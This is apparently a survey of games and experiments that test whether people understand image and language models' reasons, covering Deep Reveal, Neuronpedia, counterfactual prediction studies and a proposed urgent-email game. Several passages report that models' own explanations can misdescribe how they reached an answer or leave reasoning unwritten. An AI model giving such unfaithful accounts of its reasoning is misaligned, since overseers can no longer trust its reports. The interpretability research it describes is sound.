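ExAG comes closer than a picture-guessing game to testing whether people understand a model, because players can win by anticipating its errors. But the test is indirect, since players can also win by asking good questions, and the related answers are extra evidence about the pictures even for players who don't know why the network gave them.

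### Experiments in 2026

Recent studies have adopted only some of these controls. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) compares a new method with Grad-CAM and two others on 150 pictures. For each picture, every method's highlighted region is the same size, so no method can win by showing more. Participants were then asked which heatmap was the clearest and most accurate explanation, and were told to prefer regions that picked out the relevant pixels without being too broad. People who can see that the picture shows a dog will prefer a map that fits the dog, regardless of what the network relied on.

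In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people saw heatmaps and answered the question "which class is the model focusing on?", which is about the model, much as Morrison and colleagues had recommended. Participants identified the class more accurately and with more confidence when the researchers had corrected the heatmaps to remove highlights for objects that weren't in the picture. One illustration shows a photograph of a horse and a dog, with separate maps for each animal and for a sheep that isn't there.

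Pictures that contain more than one object, such as a dog and a horse, would improve a reveal game because the player couldn't win just by recognising something in the picture. If a network answered "dog" and its map reveals the horse, the player will guess "horse" and lose. But the player would also lose if the map were correct and the network had answered "dog" because of something near the horse, such as a stable like those in many of its training pictures of dogs.

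## How can players be asked to put a model's reasons into words?

A heatmap can show that a classifier relied on the area around a cat's nose, but not whether it used the nose, the whiskers or the texture of the fur. Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Interpretable Network Visualizations* to argue that heatmaps need descriptions in words. They built a reveal game called Deep Reveal to collect these descriptions.

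### From a network's activity to a guessing game

The researchers trained VGG-16, an older image classifier, to sort photographs into ten classes, including churches, chainsaws, parachutes and tench, a kind of fish. Each of the network's layers applies many filters, often hundreds, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing where in the picture the filter responded. That is far too many maps for people to label, so the researchers merged maps that respond to the same region.

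They used the Grad-CAM calculation to weight each feature map by its contribution to the network's answer. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature map $A_j$, the merged map for group $C$ and its weight are

$$A_C = \frac{\sum_{j \in C} w_j A_j}{\sum_{j \in C} w_j}, \qquad w_C = \sum_{j \in C} w_j.$$

The weights in a layer add up to 1 before the researchers discard the weakest maps, so a merged map with a weight of 0.3 accounts for 30% of its layer's total. Fifty photographs that the network had classified correctly produced 1,954 merged maps across nine layers.

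When people label a map by looking at the whole photograph with the region highlighted, they tend to name the photograph's subject instead of what the region contains. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of a map that covers a patch of grass on a soccer field, which people may label "soccer field". To prevent this, Deep Reveal hides everything outside the region, so a player would see only the grass.

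The player first sees the 2% of the picture where the map is strongest, along with six classes to choose from. The player can take up to five hints, which enlarge the visible area to 4.5%, 8%, 13%, 20% and 30%. Tocchetti (2024), a co-author, describes the scoring in *Model Explainability Through Human Knowledge and Crowdsourcing*. A player starts with 300 points and loses 50 for each hint. After choosing a class, the player types the features that led to the guess. The game doesn't suggest features, because a list could make players see things they would otherwise have missed. Typing any features earns another 25 points, whether or not they describe the region, so the scoring rewards accurate guesses but not accurate labels.

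The researchers shared the game with 210 people, mostly computer engineering students. The players won 90% of 7,948 rounds, using 1.6 hints per round on average, and typed 9,968 labels, or about four rounds and five labels for each map. Every player's third round showed the same easy photograph, and the researchers discarded the data of the one player who got it wrong. Players could write in Italian or English, so the researchers had to check by hand for translation errors, such as the petrol brand Esso becoming "it".

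### How a label gets its score

Software grouped labels with similar meanings and reduced each group to a single word. Bianchi and colleagues then scored each word by its frequency, minus 0.1 for every hint used by the players who typed it. They cut the score to a quarter if only players who had guessed the wrong class typed the word.

They don't say whether frequency means a number of players or a share of them. Tocchetti's version of the formula gives the same result if it means a number, and Tocchetti reads a total score of 4.2 as about five players. With $n$ for the number of players who typed the word and $H$ for the total number of hints they used, the score is

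$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} n - 0.1H & \text{if at least one of them guessed correctly,} \\ \tfrac{1}{4}(n - 0.1H) & \text{if none of them did.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the photograph shows a church, but the map responds mostly to the sky beside the steeple. Two players see a patch of sky, guess "parachute" without using a hint and type "sky". Two others use three hints each, see the steeple, guess "church" and type "steeple". The scores are

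$$\text{sky: } \tfrac{1}{4}(2 - 0) = 0.5, \qquad \text{steeple: } 2 - 0.1 \times 6 = 1.4.$$

"Steeple" wins, although "sky" describes the map better. Two players typed "steeple", and six would have to type "sky" after a wrong guess to outscore them.

Tocchetti describes the quarter weight slightly differently, as applying to every label from a player who guessed wrong. This difference can easily change the top label, because each map has only about four rounds. If one of the players who guessed "church" had also typed "sky", "sky" would score 2.7 and win under the original paper's rule, because a single correct guesser restores the label's full weight for everyone. Under Tocchetti's rule, "sky" would score 1.2 and "steeple" would still win.

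### The sky that became a steeple

The example is based on a map that Bianchi and colleagues found in one of the later layers. It focused on the sky more than on anything else, but its labels were "steeple" and "cross". They explain that players are trying to guess the class, so their labels can be imprecise when a region gives few clues to it.

The rules make this likely. A player can't tell a church from a parachute by the sky, so one who wants to win has to use hints until something more telling appears, and then truthfully gives that as the reason for the guess. The label describes what the player needed, which may lie at the edge of the region or barely show on the map. The quarter weight then penalises anyone who described the sky and guessed wrong.

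Players do name background when it helps them guess. The network relied partly on the people in photographs of tench, and the labels for that class included "person" and "hand". The tench is the only fish among the ten classes, and anglers often pose with their catch, so a hand is a good clue. Deep Reveal can therefore expose a network's reliance on something other than the object if people find it informative too. It is much less likely to expose a clue that only the network has learned, such as the source tag on the horse pictures.

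A wrong label can also distort the weights. Bianchi and colleagues merged maps in the same layer that had the same top label and added their weights, which left 1,192 maps. If a steeple map with a weight of 0.3 and a sky map with a weight of 0.2 are both labeled "steeple", the explanation will show a single steeple feature with a weight of 0.5, and the network will appear to rely on the steeple much more than it does.

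Players complained that some rounds were far harder than others, so Bianchi and colleagues suggest revealing slightly more of the picture when a map has a low weight. That would make the game fairer but probably worsen the labels, since players would see even more that the map doesn't respond to. It might be better to show each label to a second player, who has to pick the region it describes from several masked regions of the same photograph. If the first player had labelled a patch of sky "steeple", the label would lead the second player to pick a different region.

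Players' knowledge also limits the labels. For French horns, most players typed general words such as "gold" and "brass". A few typed "pipes" or "buttons", but the scoring filtered these out. Experts would know more names, but Bianchi and colleagues warn that relying too much on experts could make the network seem to draw finer distinctions than it does.

De Santis and Bianchi acknowledge in an earlier account of the project, *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach for Post-hoc Explainability of CNN-based Image Classification*, that the network doesn't necessarily use a feature just because people can classify a picture by it. A few labels passed a direct check. Tocchetti reports that the network classified a plain orange picture as a chainsaw and a pattern of fish scales as a tench. Each of these features can evidently produce the answer on its own, but this doesn't show how much it mattered in any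 particular photograph.

### What people thought of the labelled maps

Bianchi and colleagues surveyed 165 people, 71% of whom had a background in AI. Each person read a short description of every method, saw four examples of its explanations, and rated the method from 1 to 7. One version of the labelled maps covered all the layers, and a simpler one showed only the last layer with one label per map.

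| Average rating | Grad-CAM | LIME | SHAP | Labelled maps, simple | Labelled maps, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 5.99 | 4.80 | 4.95 | 6.05 | 5.92 |
| Useful | 5.91 | 4.96 | 4.87 | 5.90 | 5.92 |
| Trustworthy | 5.62 | 4.56 | 4.66 | 5.76 | 5.74 |
| Informative | 5.02 | 4.00 | 4.14 | 5.41 | 5.82 |
| Satisfying | 5.57 | 4.39 | 4.18 | 5.74 | 5.83 |

The full version was significantly better than every other method only on informativeness. On the other four measures, neither version differed reliably from Grad-CAM, which uses no words.

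Even the result for informativeness shows only that people felt better informed. An explanation with words contains more than an explanation without them, and the people in the survey couldn't know whether the words were right. Someone might have found the sky map very informative with the label "steeple". The researchers could have tested this by showing some people maps with the labels swapped. If the ratings had stayed the same, they would have had little to do with the labels' accuracy.

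The 152 players who filled in a questionnaire found the game easy to use. They gave it 80.9 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, around the 90th percentile. Its workload score was 38.1 out of 100, where lower is better. Bianchi and colleagues consider that somewhat high and suggest that guessing and labelling partial pictures takes effort.

### Asking questions about something unseen

Some games get players to put things into words by having them ask questions. In *EXP-Crowd*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) suspected that people who describe a picture mention only what it shows. In their game, one player knows only that the answer is, say, an animal, and asks yes-or-no questions about its features. The other player sees a picture of the animal, answers the questions, and after each "yes" either outlines the feature in the picture or notes that it isn't visible or is abstract.

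They tried this with 30 people and two pictures, one of a whole parrot and one of a crocodile with only its head showing. Six people just described the animals. Of the physical features they listed, 97% were visible in the parrot picture and 73% in the crocodile picture. When pairs played the game with questions about physical features, they found an average of 2 features that the crocodile picture didn't show, compared with 1.33 for the people who described it. This difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only six people describing and six matches per picture, and individuals varied widely.

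A third group could ask about anything, and two-thirds of the features they found for the crocodile were abstract. For example, players asked, "Is it carnivorous?" This question narrows down the animals well, but an image classifier can't use the answer because diet isn't visible in an image.

This game does not depend on a model. Tocchetti and colleagues say that it collects the knowledge about crocodiles that a model should use, which researchers could then compare with what the model does use. Deep Reveal's labels are more closely connected to the network, because the network determines which part of the picture the player sees first.

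*Ready Player One! Eliciting Diverse Knowledge Using A Configurable Game* (Balayn, He and colleagues, 2022) presents FindItOut, a game that collects more information from each question. In this game, which resembles the board game Guess Who?, two players see the same 8 or 16 cards, each showing a thing such as a bird or a teapot, and each player tries to work out which card the other has. Players build questions from a set phrase, such as "has" or "is used for", and up to five words of their own. They can't use the name of anything on the board.

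If the question is "does it have wings?" and the answer is "no", the asker turns over the bird. The server records that birds have wings and that the things on the cards still standing do not. It also records comparisons, for example that wings distinguish a bird from a teapot. On a full board of 16 cards, one question can produce 16 statements and 120 comparisons. The 125 paid players generated more than 150,000 records this way in 2,430 rounds, and nearly nine in ten were comparisons.

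The player who answers has a reason to lie, since a false answer misleads the opponent. Balayn and colleagues let players see each other's cards at the end and report false answers, and then discard the reported turns. Even an unreported lie should do little damage to the data, because the data come from the asker, who needs to sort the cards correctly to have any chance of winning. If the asker asks about wings and hears a false "no", they still turn over the bird, and the statement that birds have wings is still correct.

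Balayn and colleagues checked a sample and judged 90.6% of the meaningful statements correct, but only 76.2% of the comparisons. A comparison is correct only if both of its underlying statements are. These figures are rough, because the researchers did the rating themselves and often disagreed. Their agreement about correctness was 0.37, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

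Players' statements tended to become more specific as a game went on, because the remaining cards were harder to tell apart. The same principle could improve Deep Reveal if its six options always included the classes most similar to the right one. "Brass" might then no longer be enough to identify a French horn, and players would have to look for something more specific. Bianchi and colleagues chose the options at random because they worried that players would learn any fixed pattern.

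### Playing against the model

*Games for Fairness and Interpretability* (Chu, Gillani and Makini, 2020) proposed games in which a model takes part, but reported no results from them. One adapts the board game Codenames. A player gives a one-word clue to several words in a grid, and a human partner and a program both guess the words. Words that both pick don't count, so the player needs clues that let a person, but not the program, guess correctly. The clues would show what the program misses, such as a cultural reference, but not why it gave a particular answer.

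In another proposal, Beat the Banker, players see a loan application that a model has rejected and try to get it approved by making a small change that looks harmless. If changing the applicant's postcode is enough, the postcode evidently affects the model's decision, whatever the player believes about the model's reasons. A designer could ask for an explanation only after a successful change, so that players describe something that has already affected the model's output.

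### Neuronpedia

Deep Reveal's questions are about regions of a picture, while Neuronpedia's players explained single neurons, the small units that make up a network, in the language model GPT2-Small. The site began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for these neurons and grew into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Players saw text that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. A language model then scored the explanation by how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activity, a method introduced by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

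This is a better incentive than Deep Reveal's, because a player scores by describing what the neuron responds to, even if the description is dull. Under such a rule, "sky" would have beaten "steeple". But an explanation of a neuron isn't yet a reason for an output, because it doesn't show whether the neuron affected that output. Deep Reveal uses its weights to estimate this.

Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's when another language model graded them. This suggests that, by this measure, players were roughly as good at the task as GPT-4, the best language model of 2023.

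Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of a specific research question and Lin wanted the site to be useful to more researchers. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* describes the change from crowdsourcing explanations of neurons to hosting data for researchers who use sparse autoencoders, which are programs that split a model's internal activity into many separate features. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons. By March 2025, the site held more than 50 million explanations, about 5,000 times as many as players had written.

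Language models now write explanations for the site. According to Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* (2025), one of its methods modifies the one that Bills and colleagues developed. Since May 2025, the model that writes the explanation has also received the words that the feature makes the model being explained most likely to produce next. Its instructions are to be concise and to leave out filler such as "phrases related to".

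Some neurons may be impossible for anyone to explain in a short phrase, but players asked for one will still write one. When OpenAI published the original method, it warned that a neuron may represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people don't understand or have no words for.

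## How could a game check that a stated reason is the model's own?

Another player's agreement shows only that a reason is convincing, so a game that collects reasons has to test them against the model.

Suppose a language model labels emails as urgent or not urgent, and a player says the model labelled one urgent because it mentions a deadline. One way to check this reason is to see whether it helps someone predict the model's labels for other emails. Another is a counterfactual test, in which an editor removes the deadline and someone uses the reason to predict whether the label will change. A researcher could also look for the part of the model that responds to deadlines, switch it off and see whether the label changes.

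| Check | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | The reason contains information about the model's answers | Whether it names the cause or something that usually accompanies it |
| Predicting the output on changed inputs | The answer depends on the named feature as the reason implies | How the model gets from the feature to the answer |
| Intervening inside the model | The altered part affects the answer | Whether the part stands for what people think it does, and what else contributed |

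### Predicting the model's output

The easiest version is to show people an explanation and ask what the model answered. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people a photograph of a bird with four heatmaps, one for each candidate species, and asked which species the model had chosen. They left out the species' names so that people couldn't rely on their knowledge of birds. Random guesses would have been right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM's maps, people were right 69.2% of the time when the model had identified the bird correctly and 53.6% when it hadn't.

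With a network called BagNet, the figures were only 50.4% and 30.0%. These are surprisingly low, because BagNet adds up the evidence in its heatmap for each species and chooses the species with the highest total, so people only had to find the map with the most red. The four maps probably looked too much alike. Even a perfect score wouldn't have meant much, since someone could pick the reddest map without noticing which part of the bird was red.

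In another task, people saw one answer with its explanation and judged whether the model was right. They believed 54% to 67% of the wrong answers about birds, depending on the method. If a game asked players to approve explanations, they would therefore approve many that accompany wrong answers.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, hid the explanations during the test. People first studied pictures along with the model's answers and heatmaps, and then predicted its answers to new pictures without any heatmaps. They could do well only by learning a rule that carried over. Other people studied the same pictures without heatmaps, or with uninformative maps of what tends to catch the eye. Each model had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Averaged over three sessions, people's accuracy was:

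| Pictures | No heatmap | Uninformative map | Best of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) |
| Everyday objects, half of them misclassified | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (plain gradient) |

The model that sorted huskies from wolves relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass, which people could easily see once a heatmap highlighted them. No method helped with the everyday objects. The maps may have shown people which parts of the image the model used without showing what it detected there. Colin and colleagues also found that automated measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people.

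Predicting ordinary outputs is also a weak test because, if a model is usually right, a person can predict its outputs by doing the task, without using the reason. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a similar problem when language models replaced human predictors. They chose texts so that a classifier had labelled half of them correctly, which meant a predictor that always gave the right label would score 50%. Language models that saw only the task description and class names scored above 70% on several collections. To score that high, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts confused both. Adding explanations improved their scores only slightly.

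Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. When the labels were "Class_0" and "Class_1", an explanation that only revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon" beat every real explanation method, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend using more of the inputs that the model gets wrong and including an explanation that reveals what the labels mean and nothing else. If a real explanation can't beat that one, its score may also come from revealing what the labels mean.

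### Predicting the output on a changed input

If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested language models' explanations this way. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. Asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 answered no. Its explanation was sensible and correct, but it led readers to predict the opposite answer.

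Across many yes-or-no questions, people could use the explanations to infer an answer to about 59% of the changed questions, and these inferences were right about 80% of the time. As a check, Chen and colleagues made the models justify answers they had not chosen. People's accuracy fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so they were evidently using the explanations. But nobody made predictions without an explanation, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

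Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible each explanation was. These ratings had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well the explanation predicted the model's behavior. Disagreement between raters can't account for this, since their ratings correlated with each other at nearly 0.4. If players voted for the most convincing reason, their votes would be almost unrelated to how well the reason predicts what the model does.

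*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing comparison. Twenty-eight people saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a changed question, then predicted GPT-4's new answer, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

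The kind of edit mattered more than the explanation. For edits as small as replacing "all" with "some", people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly 82% of the time without an explanation, often because they assumed it would give the same answer again. When the new question reversed an assumption, such as whether a country had a king, they were right only 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

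Programs that made the same kind of prediction gained far more from explanations, between 15 and 31 percentage points on average, but they agreed with the human participants only about 60% of the time. An explanation that helps a program therefore may not help a person.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used only programs as predictors and measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

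$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}},$$

where $a$ is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, or 33%. For 18 language models, the gain was between 11% and 37%. In 5–15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking action. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

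The researchers also replaced each explanation with one that an unrelated model had written after giving the same answer. For the Claude models, the gain fell only from 30.2% to 28.0%, and the drops for the other families were similarly small. An unrelated model's explanation can therefore be almost as useful as the model's own, which is encouraging for a game in which people write the reasons. But this also means that a good prediction score is weak evidence that an explanation came from the model's knowledge of itself.

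The clearest counterfactual tests measure the effect of an edit instead of assuming it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a program that finds odd behaviour in language models and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that produces random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. After the program renamed the two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. This is strong evidence that the names misled the model, but it doesn't show what they changed inside it. Karvonen and colleagues describe their explanations as claims about behaviour, not about internal computation.

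### Intervening inside the model

A description of a neuron can predict when the neuron is active without identifying what it does. OpenAI's simulation score, which was used to grade the explanations that Neuronpedia's players wrote, measures only how well a description predicts activity. A language model uses the description to predict the neuron's activity at each word or part of a word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

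This score can be too high for vague descriptions. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a text has 1,000 words, "stop" appears ten times, and five of these follow "don't" or "won't". The description "responds to the word stop" would be wrong for five of the ten occurrences, yet its correlation with the feature's real activity would be 0.71.

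*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposed other ways to score descriptions for use with sparse autoencoders. A common one is detection, in which a language model reads the description and judges whether whole passages contain the feature. This takes less compute than estimating the activity at every word. Detection also penalises the vague description if some of the passages contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't".

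None of these scores measures whether the neuron affects the output, so *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron was active on exactly the texts that fitted GPT-4's description of it, and whether changing the neuron's activity changed the model's behaviour as the description implied. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

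People can carry out such interventions themselves if researchers build the model for it. A concept bottleneck model first scores named features, such as "plaque" in a photograph of skin, and then uses only those scores to choose its answer. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 skin specialists and trainees diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 other participants played blackjack. All 12 specialists and trainees and most of the other participants could see the scores, and many could move a slider for each score and watch the model's answer.

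Moving a slider shows exactly how the answer depends on that score, so the player doesn't have to trust an explanation. But only 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders used them, and only about one in eight of their changes altered the model's suggested move. Furby and colleagues found that people needed several interactions to understand the model, and that their accuracy at the task did not rise significantly. A game would have to reward players for exploring the model this way. The sliders also don't guarantee that a score called "plaque" responds only to plaque.

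Most language models have no such sliders, so a researcher has to find the part of the model that corresponds to a player's reason before changing it. Changing the wrong part would make a good reason look false. Even the right change may have no effect if another part can produce the same answer, as when a classifier recognises a dog without its face.

Reading a model's internal activity without changing it has so far helped less than one might expect in predicting the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues had a program estimate the probability that an edit would change a language model's behaviour, using three tools that describe the model's internal activity in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions presented the feature as a cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of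 the edits that changed the behaviour.

The counterfactual test is the most practical of the three checks for a game, because it requires only the ability to run the model and players can understand it without knowing anything about neurons. Researchers could then use internal interventions to check only the reasons that pass.

### A game about urgent emails

The following game is a proposal. Researchers have tested its parts separately, but no published experiment appears to have tested them together. Hong and Roth's experiment is the closest, but its explanations came from the model instead of players.

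The first player, the writer, sees an email one clause at a time. After each clause, the writer gives the probability that the model will call the full email urgent. At the end, the writer sees the model's answer and types a reason for it. A second player, the reader, sees only this reason and several edited emails, and gives the probability that the model will call each one urgent. Other readers give probabilities for the same emails without seeing a reason.

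Suppose the writer has noticed over many rounds that the model labels an email urgent if the sender wants a call the same day, whatever the call is about. The game depends on the writer playing enough rounds to notice such habits. ClickMe did not depend on this, and its players showed little sign of learning the network's habits. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Clause revealed | Writer's probability of "urgent" |
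|---|---|
| Hi all, | 30% |
| the heating in the Leeds office has failed | 50% |
| and the pipes may freeze tonight. | 60% |
| Please call me today. | 95% |
| Regards, Dana | 95% |

The model answers "urgent". The jump from 60% to 95% records which clause the writer thought mattered, before the writer has to explain anything. If the writer then typed "the pipes may freeze", researchers could reasonably doubt that this was the writer's real view.

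The game scores each probability $p$ with the Brier rule:

$$B = (p - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the model answers "urgent" and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A player who says 95% and is right loses 0.0025, and one who says 95% and is wrong loses 0.9025. If a player believes that the chance is $q$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. A player who believes 70% therefore expects to lose 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, note that only such rules encourage people to report what they really believe. Giving a probability for every letter was a strain on the players in Cover and King's gambling experiment, but an email has only a few clauses.

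After the writer gives a reason, the editor prepares four versions of the email. One group of readers sees the reason "it asks for a call today, and the topic doesn't matter". A second group sees a different writer's reason, "the pipes may freeze". A control group sees no reason. The table shows each group's average probabilities of "urgent", with each group treated as a single reader. These numbers are also invented.

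| Edit | Model's answer | "Call today" | "Pipes may freeze" | No reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Today" becomes "next week" | Not urgent | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| The heating and pipes become a change to a cake order | Urgent | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Both of these changes | Not urgent | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Leeds becomes York | Urgent | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| **Average Brier score** | | **0.025** | **0.368** | **0.233** |

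A reason earns the difference between the control group's score and its own readers' score:

$$G = B_{\text{control}} - B_{\text{reason}}.$$

"Call today" scores 0.208 and "pipes may freeze" scores −0.135. The second score is negative because that reason leads readers to make worse predictions than they would with no reason. Under agreement scoring, "pipes may freeze" would probably have won, because most people would consider it the obvious reason. A label like Deep Reveal's "steeple" for a patch of sky would also lose points if it led readers to mispredict the network.

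Guo and colleagues define an explanation's behavioural value as the causal effect of showing it to people, so measuring it requires a control group who don't see the explanation. Assigning readers to the groups at random would also prevent gains from practice being mistaken for a benefit of the reason. The effect may well be small, because Guo and colleagues cite a review of 370 studies of decisions made with AI help, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

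The design needs a second control for leaks. A reason usually reveals the model's original answer, which could help readers even if the rest of the reason is useless. In the example, the answer stays the same for two edits and changes for the other two, so knowing the original answer doesn't help overall. As a further check, some readers could see only the sentence "the model answered urgent", much as Poché and colleagues tested explanations that only revealed the label.

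One reader's luck could easily affect the writer's score more than the quality of the reason does, so the score should be an average over several readers. Comparing two kinds of reason would take many more readers. If a reason improved the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions by only the two percentage points that Hong and Roth observed, researchers would need roughly 9,000 predictions with the reason and 9,000 without it to detect the improvement reliably.

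### Where the game could go wrong

**A shortened email is a different input.** Running the model on each partial email may not show which clause determines its answer on the full email. The model could call "Hi all," not urgent because the email is almost empty, and its answer could change at the fourth clause because the email now contains a request of any kind. The game avoids part of this problem by asking the writer about the full email throughout. To test a clause, the editor should replace it with a neutral one of similar length and leave the rest of the email unchanged. Since each replacement has a meaning of its own, the editor should try several.

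**An edit can change several things at once.** Replacing "Please call me today" with "No need to reply" removes both the deadline and the request, and either could be why the model's answer changes. Karvonen and colleagues used language models to filter out edits with this problem. Their program also tested several versions of the same idea. In the code example, the names "upper" and "lower" caused the same error as "max" and "min", while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, as "a" and "b" did. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one pair of names caused the result.

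*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns that changing only one thing at a time can miss reasons that depend on a combination, such as a deadline that matters only when the sender is a manager. The paper therefore compares real cases that differ in up to two features. An email game should likewise include some edits that change one feature and some that change two. The edits should also stay close to the original email, because a reader can't predict the model's answer to a completely different email without knowing the model's beliefs about other subjects.

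Sometimes an answer changes for no reason that anyone could predict, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues ran each prompt 30 times. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was at most 15. They discarded the cases in between. An email game could do the same, or score readers against the share of runs in which the model answered "urgent". If that share is $f$, the average Brier score over the runs is

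$$(p-f)^2 + f(1-f).$$

The reader can't control the second term. It reaches 0.25 when the model is evenly split, so even a perfect reason would appear to fail if researchers compared its readers' scores with zero.

**A stated reason can predict a model's answers well and still misdescribe how the model reached them.** Claude said it carried the one when adding, which would let a reader correctly predict its answers to other sums, but researchers found a different process inside the model. In the email game, "it asks for a call today" would predict as well as "it contains the word today" if every test email had both or neither. The editor can separate the two reasons by writing an email that fits only one of them, such as "Please call me before midnight" or "Today was quiet". An opponent could be good at finding such edits, much as an opposing revealer looks for misleading patches.

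But if two reasons imply the same answer to every possible email, editing the email can't show which one the model uses. Only an intervention inside the model could show that, and only if researchers can find the relevant parts. Until they do, they should record the reason as a rule that predicts the model's answers, not as the process that produces them.

**Players may learn the editor's habits.** Suppose the editor usually changes the clause that the writer mentions, and the answer usually changes as a result. Readers will learn to predict a different answer whenever they see signs of editing near the reason's topic. The control group can't do this because it doesn't know what the writer mentioned, so the reason will seem better than it is.

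The editor can make the habit less useful by including edits to the mentioned clause that leave the answer unchanged, and edits to other clauses that change it. Karvonen and colleagues' edits without an effect were convincing because the program that chose them had predicted they would have one. Using several editors would also help. Researchers could test whether readers are still exploiting a pattern by giving some of them a false reason that names a clause at random. If these readers beat the control group, the editor's choices are revealing information about the answer.

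Readers may also judge urgency well on their own and barely use the reason. The remedy is to include many emails on which the model disagrees with most people, such as the urgent call about a cake. Readers can't predict those answers from common sense, so any advantage has to come from knowing the model.

### Revealing the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. A game could reveal this reasoning sentence by sentence, instead of the email, and ask players to predict the final answer. The game would be easy to build, and probably quite easy to win because the last few sentences often state the answer. But a correct prediction wouldn't show that players knew which sentences had influenced the model.

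Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning affects a later one. They took the written reasoning of two models on simple maths problems, removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. Eighty people then saw the original text with four earlier sentences marked, and had to choose the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. As a hint, they also saw the beginning of the changed sentence.

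Participants averaged 29% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a scientific education or experience with AI. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time. A game that accepted a reason whenever at least half of its players agreed on it would have accepted mostly wrong reasons.

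Accuracy was 37.8% for the model DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B. A score reliably below 25%, the level expected from guessing, suggests that people were drawn to the wrong sentences. One example shows how this could happen. A problem says that James runs sprints of 60 metres, and the model later writes that each sprint is 60 metres. The natural choice is an earlier sentence that repeats the distance, but removing it made no difference, probably because the model could still read the distance in the problem. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model started a different kind of sentence.

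The result is therefore not as bad as it sounds. People may have correctly identified where the information came from, while the test measured what had triggered the next sentence. Levy and colleagues also measured changes to a later step, not to the final answer, which usually matters more to a user. Still, players shouldn't assume that a sentence influenced the model just because it would be a good reason in a human argument.

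Written reasoning can still help with counterfactual prediction. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a program reads a model's reasoning about one question and predicts its answer to a changed version of it. The program is told not to assume that the model will be right, which would also be good advice for human players. However, neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth found reasoning written before an answer clearly better for such predictions than an explanation written afterwards.

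The more serious limitation is that players see only what the model writes down. A model may do part of its reasoning without writing it, and if later models do more of this, more of the reasons behind their answers could be missing from the text. A strong model probably doesn't need to write anything before sorting an email, because the task is so simple.

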